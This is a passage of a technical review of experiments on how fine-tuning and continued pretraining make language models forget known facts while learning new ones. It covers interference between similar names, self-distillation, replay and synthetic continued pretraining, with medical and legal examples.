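Kaplan and colleagues recreated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment using only the highest and lowest levels of knowledge, HighlyKnown and Unknown. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts from each level. Each fact concerned the country a place is in, a capital city, or a work's language or country of origin. They kept other HighlyKnown facts of the same four types out of training and used these *held-out known facts* to measure how much the training damaged what the model already knew.

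Within two epochs, the model had learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, to 78.0%. The decline stopped once the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts. As in 2024, held-out accuracy stayed stable in the control without unknown facts, where it ended at 95.8%.

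Larger models were affected somewhat less. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. The damage was greater for facts the model knew less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, which the parent model gets right with only some prompts, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Many rare specialist facts are probably of this kind.

The parent model correctly answered about 15–17% of the WeaklyKnown questions, which test its weakest facts. Training on known facts alone, the control condition, cut that to 4–5%, while training on the mixture left it at about 14%. A dataset made up entirely of well-known facts can therefore also make a model lose answers, though only those it could barely produce before.

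To see which weights were involved, Kaplan and colleagues updated some layers and froze the rest.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training facts correct | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. Training part of the feed-forward layers gave results in between: when two of their three matrices were trained, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and got 88.3% of the held-out ones right. The more the model learned, the more it forgot, whichever weights were trained. Like early stopping, freezing layers therefore helps only a developer who can do without the new facts. Even then, it is unclear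 which layers to freeze. In a passage on the larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting and that only a single attention matrix is safe. This conflicts with their figures for the small model.

### Names that resemble one another

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the same model invented facts about places. Every question had the form "Which country is X located in?", and every answer was a real country. Only the place names differed. Some combined pieces of real names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

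The model learned every invented fact in both conditions, at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by only about 4 points with a million identifiers.

An intermediate test used 10,000 facts and replaced one or two tokens of each name that resembled a real one with pieces of identifiers. Before any training, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare the parent model's representations of the new names with those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

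| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This graded pattern is the best evidence for interference. It counts heavily against the storage explanation for this model, since a million new facts of either kind should have taken up similar room. However, the test would not have detected losses in unrelated abilities.

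It is weaker evidence against the behavioural explanation. A random identifier looks nothing like a place name, so the model could learn to guess for identifiers while treating real names as before. Kang and colleagues' results make that plausible, since their models' answers changed with how familiar a question was. Accuracy on known facts also doesn't measure whether the model had become more likely to invent a country for a place it had never encountered.

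Kaplan and colleagues repeated the million-fact test with invented countries and with random codes as answers, and the type of answer hardly mattered. Name-like places caused falls of 38 to 41 points in both cases, while identifiers caused falls of about 4 points.

### Why similar names interfere

Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that pairs each subject with an answer. Let $k_x$ be the vector that represents subject $x$ (its key) and $u_y$ the vector for answer $y$. The memory is a matrix

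$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^{\top} W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a_j$ adds $\eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_j^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old subject $h$, this changes the score of answer $y$ by

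$$\delta = \eta\, \langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote inner products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. The first factor depends on the answers, and the second on how closely the new subject resembles the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar keys. If the new subject were an identifier whose key was at right angles to Milan's, learning that it is in Greece would not change that score.

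Over $M$ new facts, the disturbance to subject $h$ grows with

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_j, k_h \rangle^2$$

The model loses an old answer when the disturbance from new facts exceeds that answer's margin, which is its lead over the most likely wrong answer. That fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts, whose margins are presumably smaller.

However, the formula fails a numerical check. With the similarities in the table, 10,000 name-like places give an $S_h$ of about 5,000 and a million identifiers give about 200,000. The identifiers should therefore cause far more forgetting, but they caused about 4 points, compared with 10 for the places. Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to the order of effects. It predicts the order correctly when the number of facts is fixed, but the raw similarity of 0.45 evidently overstates how much the identifiers interfere.

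*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason. In this account, all keys share a common component, through which learning each new fact pushes every stored fact. The pushes go in the same direction if the new answers all belong to one part of the vocabulary, but mostly cancel if the answers are spread widely. Kaplan and colleagues spread the invented places evenly across real countries, so the similarity shared by all names may have done little harm, and the damage may have come from the extra similarity between name-like names.

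### Hidden or erased

A model can stop answering a question correctly without having lost the fact. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on short documents about either invented people with random attributes or real products whose makers the model did not know, and tracked its recall of facts it had answered correctly beforehand. In both cases, recall of the old facts fell before the model had learned many new ones. With the invented people, recall recovered as training continued, even though the old facts never reappeared in the data, and later declined slowly. Recall never recovered with the real products.

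The researchers attribute the difference to whether a subject's name is a clue to the answer. A car's name is a clue that its maker is a car company, so a general shift towards such answers remains useful throughout training and keeps hiding the old facts. An invented person's name offers no such clue, so the shift stops helping once the model has learned each person separately, and training reverses it. To test whether the old facts had survived, the researchers removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost answers for both kinds of subject, while removing a random direction restored none. They studied only one model, and the two sets of subjects also differ in other ways.

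In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same order with an artificial grammar and bilingual text. Outputs changed quickly, and internal representations changed much later.

### Learning the new facts without losing the old

If much of the damage is a shift in the model's outputs, a penalty on such shifts should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with *self-distillation*. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

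$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_j/\tau) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\right)$$

averaged over the training batch. Here $z_j$ holds the model's raw scores for every possible token at position $j$, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the distributions favour the top tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

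The penalty works against learning a new fact, because the teacher doesn't give the correct answer. The model still learned the new facts almost as completely as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below the peak.

| Method, at its best setting | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Stronger weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
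| Penalty on distance from the saved weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights, elastic weight consolidation protects those that seem most important for old knowledge, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights while leaving the originals unchanged. Developers often choose LoRA for specialist models because it needs less computing power. In this test it prevented only about a third of the 15-point fall.

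The penalty's effect also depends on which outputs it covers. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position still limited forgetting to about 3 points. When the penalty covered 76 random tokens instead, forgetting was about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The probable tokens include the closest alternatives to the old answer, where interference would cause errors.

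Marek and colleagues found that a related penalty worked in a more practical setting. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and penalised changes to its predictions on text that the model had generated itself. The penalty almost eliminated the fall in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers. They had another model find the factual content in the data and turn it into short questions. They then measured forgetting on the 229 held-out questions that the parent model knew well. A judge model compared the tuned models' replies to 200 instructions against reference answers.

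| Model | Held-out known facts correct at the end | Replies preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

During ordinary fine-tuning, factual accuracy first rose to 86.9% and then fell by 7.4 points. It ended only 2.6 points below the parent model, a difference of about six questions out of 229. The result supports self-distillation on realistic data, but it also suggests that forgetting is much milder when familiar and unfamiliar facts are scattered through ordinary prose.

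### When a whole type of fact is new

In a specialist dataset, one kind of fact may be entirely new to the model, such as the doses of this year's drugs, while other kinds are familiar. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this case with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of them to teach it those facts. They used half of these 2,000 people for the known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for testing. They drew the unknown facts from the remaining 1,000 people.

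The researchers trained one model on known facts of all four types. For each of four other models, they replaced all the facts of one type with unknown ones.

| Type made wholly unknown | Test accuracy on that type, all facts known | Test accuracy on that type, after replacement | Accuracy on Wikidata questions (19.9% with all facts known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
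| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| University subject | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected type fell by more than half, although the model already contained the facts about the people in the test. Accuracy on the other three types, for which training still included known facts, fell by only one or two points on average. It fell more on real-world questions from Wikidata, for which training included no known facts.

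Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one type. When the known facts of that type stayed in the training set, accuracy fell gradually until unknown facts dominated, then dropped sharply. When they removed the known facts, even a small number of unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. So the same few hundred questions about new drugs could do more harm alone than in a larger set that also covers drugs the model already knows. Removing the known facts also removes practice at recalling that type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unknown ones.

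The pattern held for real facts from EntityQuestions, where accuracy on the affected type fell by 37% relative to the model trained on known facts. The relative drop was no smaller in larger models, at 81% in Qwen3 8B and 74% in Qwen 2.5 32B after a single epoch of training.

The damage spread mainly to tasks worded like the trained one. The researchers built 12 reasoning tasks, such as giving the tenth anniversary of a person's death, and trained the model on one at a time, using unknown people. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.6% when the test question had the same form as the trained one, by 16.6% when the wording was similar but the meaning differed (an even birth year instead of an odd one), and by only 6.7% when the meaning was the same but the wording differed.

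The detailed results also show that such a fall may reveal little about which facts the model still stores. Training on the anniversaries of unknown people's deaths reduced accuracy on the anniversary task from 67.7% to 9.1%. But when asked directly when the people in that task had died, the model was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% without the unknown facts. It still had the dates but could no longer use them to answer the anniversary questions.

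Dang and colleagues link the damage to attention. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name and more to the rest of the question when it produced an answer. Forcing the attention layers' outputs to stay close to their original values reduced the damage. But on the Wikidata questions, this constraint improved accuracy even though attention to the name fell further, so reduced attention to the name cannot be the whole cause.

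A simpler remedy was to put known facts last. The researchers trained a model on unknown facts of all four types, then on a final batch of known facts that made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was well above that of a model trained on the same examples in random order. The method also helped with types of fact that the final batch did not cover, another sign that the old facts were still there. A developer would also have to check that the model still knows the new facts after this last stage.

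Continued pretraining on the same questions and answers also did harm, though it was mild with a batch size of 16. Accuracy on known birth years was 56.0% after training on unknown ones, against 65.5% with known facts throughout. Cutting the batch size to 1, which gave 16 times as many weight updates, lowered these figures to 1.9% and 41.9%. The loss used in continued pretraining therefore gives no protection by itself if the text still consists of bare questions and answers.

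### Drugs, genes and court cases

Specialist fields are full of similar names. Sitagliptin and linagliptin are both diabetes drugs, CYP2C9 and CYP2C19 are related genes, and thousands of American criminal cases have titles that begin "State v.". Short question sets about such subjects should do more harm than the same number of questions about unrelated ones, though this is an inference from the experiments above, not a finding.

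New facts should mainly harm what the model knows about closely related ones. Teaching a model about a new gliptin, for example, should endanger its knowledge of existing gliptins more than its knowledge of antibiotics. Questions written from a template ("What is the usual adult dose of X?") should make this worse, because they would share wording as well as similar names. A training set made only of newly approved drugs should do the most harm, because it would contain no drug facts the model already knows. Legal citations look like random identifiers but should offer little protection, because in most questions the citation is the answer and the case name is the subject, and only the subject's name mattered in Kaplan and colleagues' test.

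Many drug names give clues to the answers to questions about them, as the product names in Palit and colleagues' experiment did, because the World Health Organization assigns standard endings to many drug classes. If the account of hidden facts is right, answers that a model loses while learning about such drugs may not return with further training.

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise with tests on existing models. The models often described invented drugs with real endings, such as "dimicillin", as members of the class the ending indicates. Of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, 79% contained claims traceable to actual drugs. OLMo 3 7B also confused real drugs that share an ending, attributing naphazoline's mechanism to antazoline. It relied more on the ending for drugs that were rare in its training data, so the specialist facts a model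 knows least well may also be the most vulnerable to interference.

The same study compared Meditron3, a medically tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B, with Qwen itself. In a multiple-choice test on 653 drugs, both models relied mainly on the ending of the drug's name in about the same number of cases, 204 and 206. In open questions, Meditron3 treated almost any string as a real drug, including nonsense words with no medical ending. This looks more like a tendency to answer whether or not the drug exists than interference between similar names, though the comparison does not show which part of the medical training caused it.

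Mo and colleagues did not train models on new drug facts or count lost ones, and no known experiment does so for drugs, genes or court cases. Such an experiment would be straightforward to run. Many drugs have a company code during development and receive a generic name later, so researchers could teach a model the same unknown facts under either label and then test it on known facts about drugs of the same class. The generic names should do more damage if interference is the main cause, and about the same damage if the model is simply learning to answer whether or not it knows.

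## Continued pretraining on documents: what is learned, what is lost and in what order

A developer who wants a model to learn about new drugs can train it on documents describing the drugs instead of on questions and answers. This should do less harm, because documents don't show anyone answering a question and they repeat many facts in varied wording. Developers can also add *replay*, which means mixing general text, or text from earlier training, into the new documents so that the model keeps training on what it has already learned.

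On the other hand, continued pretraining uses far more text. The longest runs in the 2024 experiment covered about 307,000 short answers, counting repeats, so probably only a million or two tokens counted toward the loss. One corpus of German medical text discussed below has 9.5 billion tokens, all of which count. Developers group documents into large batches, so the number of updates doesn't grow in proportion, but there are still far more chances to change weights that hold old facts.

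### Confident predictions about strangers

To control every fact in the training documents, Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. They built the sentences from a pool of templates and kept some templates back for each person to use in testing, so the model could not do well by reciting memorised sentences.

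They measured knowledge by the loss on the words that state an attribute, such as the employer's name. As a baseline they used a model that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. The best loss such a model can reach is the entropy of the values:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of people with value $v$. Suppose there are 100 equally common employers. The baseline is then $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If a model instead gives one employer a probability of 90% for a person it has never encountered, and divides the rest evenly, it will usually be wrong and its average loss will be about 6.8. A loss above the baseline on unseen people therefore means that the model is overconfident.

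Early in training, the model learned how common each value was. Its loss then stayed at the baseline for a time roughly proportional to the number of people. When it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident, false predictions about people it had not seen in training, and its loss on them rose above the baseline. It was less confident about these people than about those in its training data, so its confidence still gave some indication of what it had learned.

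This is evidence that training without question-answer pairs can also produce fabrication, since the model had never seen a question. But every invented biography named an employer, so the training text contained nothing like an admission of ignorance. Medical documents do contain some, such as a guideline's statement that nobody has established a safe dose in pregnancy. It is not known whether such statements teach a model any caution, and this experiment couldn't test that.

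### New people push out old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then trained the finished model on biographies of new people. They call this step fine-tuning, but here it counts as continued pretraining because the text was of the same kind as before. Within a few hundred steps, the model's performance on the original people collapsed, and it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model began to learn the new facts only with longer training.

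When the researchers instead trained the model further on a subset of the original people, they saw no such damage. As in the 2024 experiment, extra training did no harm when it introduced no unfamiliar facts.

Adding replay, here biographies of the original people, reduced how much old knowledge the model had lost by the end of training and helped it regain some of what it had lost, but did not prevent the initial collapse. A developer who relies on replay therefore has to train long enough to benefit from it. A model taken from the first few hundred steps could be worse than the original model on old facts and no better on new ones.

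To find out why old knowledge was lost, Zucchet and colleagues first checked the attention patterns, which barely changed. They then reproduced the main results in a toy network with a single feed-forward hidden layer and no attention. They conclude that new associations corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers. Dang and colleagues linked the damage in their experiments to attention, so the mechanism may depend on the task. Zucchet and colleagues describe the old knowledge as erased but, unlike Palit and colleagues, they did not try to recover it from the weights, so some of it may only have been hidden.

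The setting is also extreme, because the model was tiny and every fact about the new people was unknown to it. A medical textbook repeats some claims the model already knows, which provides a little replay.

### How much replay recovers

Larger models trained on real medical text show a milder version of the same pattern. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (*ADEPT*, 2025) trained four models on medical documents and questions in several languages, with and without general text mixed in, then tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in English.

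| Parent model | Parent's MMLU score | After medical training | After medical training with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.9% | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 60.0% |

Replay recovered about 13% to 35% of the lost points. It changed each model's scores on three medical exams by no more than 1.7 points.

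Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they may not have tuned replay as carefully as they could have. Their method duplicates the layers that matter least for general text and trains only the copies, with smaller updates for the parts that matter more. Models trained this way scored within 0.3 points of the original models on MMLU. That suggests the loss is avoidable, although an average exam score can't show whether a model lost particular facts or became worse at taking the exam.

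### The early drop in medical scores

If new documents disturb old abilities before they teach much, a model's scores should fall at first and then recover. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained OpenLlama 3B on 50 billion tokens of medical text selected from a web crawl and tested it after every 5 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose above its starting level. TinyLlama, a smaller model, showed the same pattern.

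Meanwhile, the model steadily improved at predicting Wikipedia articles about medical terms. It was apparently learning medicine while its medical scores fell.

Guo and colleagues explain this with an idea from research on image classifiers, the *stability gap*. They split each update to the weights into two parts:

$$g = \alpha\, g_{\text{plasticity}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{stability}}$$

The plasticity part fits the new text, the stability part preserves old abilities, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When training on new text begins, the plasticity part is large because the text is unfamiliar, and the stability part is small because the old abilities are still intact. Those abilities therefore decline until the decline makes the stability part large enough to counter it. The researchers propose that the ability affected is instruction following, which a model needs in order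 to use its medical knowledge in a test.

The model's scores on general common-sense tasks also fell and then recovered, which supports this explanation. The upper layers, which the researchers associate with task-specific knowledge, initially changed less than the lower ones, and they interpret this as a sign of a weak stability signal. This evidence is indirect, because the size of a change in a layer doesn't show what the change was for. The recovery is more informative. If training had erased the medical facts needed for the tests, the model would have had to relearn them from later text, whereas a disturbed skill can return as soon as the model practises general skills again. The experiment did not track individual answers, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

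Three changes made the drop smaller or shorter:

- training on 5 billion tokens several times over instead of 50 billion tokens once;
- choosing the 5 billion tokens that most resembled a high-quality medical reference collection;
- copying the mixture of the original pretraining data, with medical text in place of the general web pages (82% of the total) and the other sources left as they were.

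The last of these is a form of replay. Together, the changes raised average medical accuracy from the parent model's 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget, and general scores also improved. Repetition helped here because the text was no longer unfamiliar after the first pass, and the best result came on the fourth pass.

The published version of this work, *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), reports the drop and recovery across several model sizes and domains and adds experiments on legal text.

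### Answers gained and answers lost

A model's average score can stay steady even as it loses many correct answers and gains many others. To measure this, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, compared six models question by question before and after continued pretraining. They trained each model on educational web pages crawled after its original data ended, and tested it on questions about news from before and after that cutoff.

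They sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly before and after the new training. An *acquired* answer was wrong before and right after. A *forgotten* answer, called a lost answer here, was right before and wrong after. A *retained* answer was right both times, and the remaining answers were wrong both times. The change in accuracy is the acquired share minus the forgotten share. Each table cell gives those two shares as percentages of all questions in the group.

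| Model | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after cutoff | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 7.8 / 5.7 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 15.1 / 11.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.2 / 10.8 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
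| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

Most models gained more correct answers than they lost, but all of them lost some. The individual figures need some caution because, for OLMo 2 7B on older true/false questions, the shares of answers gained and lost imply a net gain of 16.7 points, while the accuracies that Öncel and colleagues report elsewhere rose by only 7 points, from 62% to 69%.

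They then pooled 191 pairs of acquisition and forgetting rates from different models, learning rates, datasets and training methods. The two rates rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, and the best-fitting line was

$$\text{forgetting} = 0.60 \times \text{acquisition} + 0.025$$

On a test of 1,000 questions, if further training corrects 100 of the parent's wrong answers, the line predicts that it will also make $0.60 \times 100 + 25 = 85$ right answers wrong, for a net gain of 15. If it corrects 200, the line predicts 145 losses and a net gain of 55, so the second 100 corrections add only 60 losses. Training that corrects fewer than about 63 answers should lose more right answers than it gains.

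The line is only a rough guide, since a correlation of 0.68 means it accounts for about 46% of the variation. It predicts that OLMo 2 7B will forget 18% of the older true/false questions, about twice the 9.3% in the table. Many of the pairs also come from the same few models, so they are not 191 independent tests.

Öncel and colleagues attribute the link to interference between facts, but guessing could also explain it. A model that guessed at random on true/false questions both before and after training would be counted as acquiring 25% of them and forgetting 25%, without learning or losing anything. The table suggests that guessing matters. The parent models could seldom have known the answers to questions about later events, so most of their right answers there must have been inferences or luck. Yet all six models "forgot" more true/false answers about later events than about earlier ones.

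The multiple-choice results are better evidence of real loss. Five of the six models lost more correct answers about the period before the cutoff, which their original training could have covered, than about the period after it. For Llama 3.2 3B, the shares lost were 10.8% before the cutoff and 2.4% after it.

Öncel and colleagues also tested the models on news published after their training data ended, and five of six still improved. The average gain was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main questions about later events. They use this to show that the models had not simply memorised articles. But it also means that a good part of the improvement came from something other than learning the facts tested, perhaps better background knowledge or more practice with similar text.

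#### Hidden replay and the proposed recipe

Average scores on questions from before the cutoff rose in five of six models, probably in large part because of the data. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in each new crawl had never appeared in an earlier one, so the "new" text included many pages that the models could have trained on before. These pages acted as unplanned replay. Öncel and colleagues point out that web crawls normally overlap in this way, and that a developer who updates a general model will get the same protection. A hospital that trains on its own records will get it only by deliberately adding general text.

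The method they propose is a recipe made from ordinary parts:

1. Use a small, carefully filtered set of recent text. For most models, 6 billion tokens of the best pages worked about as well as 40 billion of lower quality.
2. Choose a moderate learning rate, around $3 \times 10^{-5}$ if factual recall matters most, and tune it on questions from a period held back for testing.
3. If memory is short, train with LoRA at a rank of at least 128, which worked about as well as training all the weights.
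4. Keep the run short, because scores levelled off within the first third of training.
5. Do this before any instruction training, which preserved the gains.

The second step needs separate tuning advice. The suggested learning rate came from a full set of trials on only one model, Gemma 3 1B. OLMo 2 1B improved at $10^{-6}$ but fell slightly below its parent model at $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, and Llama 3.2 1B did worse at $10^{-5}$ than at any lower rate. Models learn more and forget more as the learning rate rises, and at the highest rates forgetting catches up with learning.

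Repeated updates did not increase the damage. After three rounds of training on successive half-years of text, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.535 on questions from before the cutoff, compared with 0.536 at the start. Those rounds, too, contained re-crawled pages.

### Why a small corpus teaches so little

The web repeats most facts many times, while a company's manuals or a hospital's protocols may state a fact only once. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, studied this problem with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They trained Llama 3 8B on the texts, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them without showing it the texts again.

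The parent model scored 39.49%. Training it on the raw texts, with general text as replay, lowered its score, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the amount of replay.

They suggest two reasons. The books are a narrow sample of English, so heavy training on them may damage general ability. Each fact also appears in too few forms. A model that learns "A is B" often fails to recall that B is A (the reversal curse), and a single statement in a book gives the fact in only one direction.

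EntiGraph addresses this problem by using another language model to write new text about the same material. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. Then, using the document as context, it writes about how pairs and groups of three from the list are related. For the dorvalimine passage, one discussion might cover the drug and the kidneys, and another might cover gout and the usual dose. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token in the original documents.

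After two passes over the synthetic text, again with replay, Llama 3 8B scored 56.22%. Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Simple paraphrases of the books helped much less, and their benefit grew more slowly, up to the 38 million tokens tested. Letting the parent model search the original books raised its score to 60.35%, so training on the synthetic text provided about 80% of the benefit of searching.

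Yang and colleagues account for the gain with a simple model of memorisation. The source documents state a fraction $p$ of all possible relations between pairs of things, and a model trained on them learns only those. Each synthetic document picks a pair at random and, if a chain of stated relations connects the two, writes the whole chain out. After $t$ documents, the share of relations that the model knows is approximately

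$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

where $C$ is the share that a reader could deduce but the documents never state, $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of those in group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one synthetic document reveals a given relation in that group. Relations that lie on many chains appear early and obscure ones late, so progress slows over time. The curve fits the measured accuracies closely. It also has a ceiling, because rewriting cannot supply a fact that the documents neither state nor imply.

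The mathematical model assumes every deduced relation is true, so it omits a risk of training on generated text in medicine. A generated discussion might include a dose for elderly patients that was deduced from the kidneys' role but never tested in a trial, and the language model would then learn this guess as a fact.

The study also provides one of the few direct counts of false claims after document training. The researchers instruction-tuned the trained models and asked them to summarise the books from only the title and author's name. GPT-4 split each summary into single claims and checked them against the book. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the raw texts made more false claims but added hardly any important true ones. The EntiGraph model added true claims with only a small increase in false ones, comparable to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

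So a model that has half-learned a document may fabricate more about it than one that has learned it well. The comparison did not include the parent model with the same instruction training, so it cannot show whether either kind of document training increased fabrication. It also did not test other subjects. Earlier experiments in *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) support the more hopeful reading. Including specialised data such as scientific text in pretraining greatly reduced hallucination in that field, while simply adding more tokens made little difference. These experiments concerned pretraining in general, and their measure counted any false statement, whether the model forgot the fact or never learned it.

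### Sounding expert before knowing more

A model trained on medical text learns its style as well as its facts, but may not learn both at the same time. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, tracked both in eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass over 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and saved 18 checkpoints along the way.

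They measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions in German. For open answers, they gave each checkpoint and its parent the same 216 medical prompts and had GPT-5 mini choose the better reply. To compare the speed of the two kinds of progress, they fitted a curve to each:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

where $x$ is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ the starting score, $A$ the level at which the curve flattens, and $\tau$ the pace. The model reaches 90% of its gain after $\tau \ln 10$ tokens.

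| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of the judge | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in the mix of words used | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

By these medians, a model that has made 90% of its progress in the judge's preference has made about 67% of its progress in accuracy. This gap may not be real. Preference levelled off before accuracy in five of the six models where the researchers could compare the two, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.06$, against a threshold of 0.05). They estimated the typical delay at 1.5 billion tokens, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion, which includes zero. Doll and colleagues call it a consistent tendency and do not claim a precise figure.

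Other evidence supports this. When the judge scored qualities separately, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept improving to the end of training. The change in the mix of words, which was measured without a judge, mostly happened within the first 2 billion tokens.

The likely reason is repetition. Almost every medical document contains the field's vocabulary and turns of phrase, so training repeats them constantly. A particular dose or side effect may appear only a few times in a billion tokens, and Chang and colleagues found that the gain from each exposure fades unless another follows soon enough. After brief continued pretraining, a model can therefore write like a doctor but have little more medical knowledge than it had before.

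That could make its errors more dangerous, because readers may trust a professional tone, but it is not evidence that errors become more frequent. The preference test doesn't count false claims, and a multiple-choice test doesn't let the model invent an answer or decline to give one. Doll and colleagues did not test refusals, and no medical expert checked the replies. The judge's factuality scores rose during training in the models that gained most on the exam questions. If anything, this suggests fewer false statements, though the scores are only as good as GPT-5 mini's medical knowledge.

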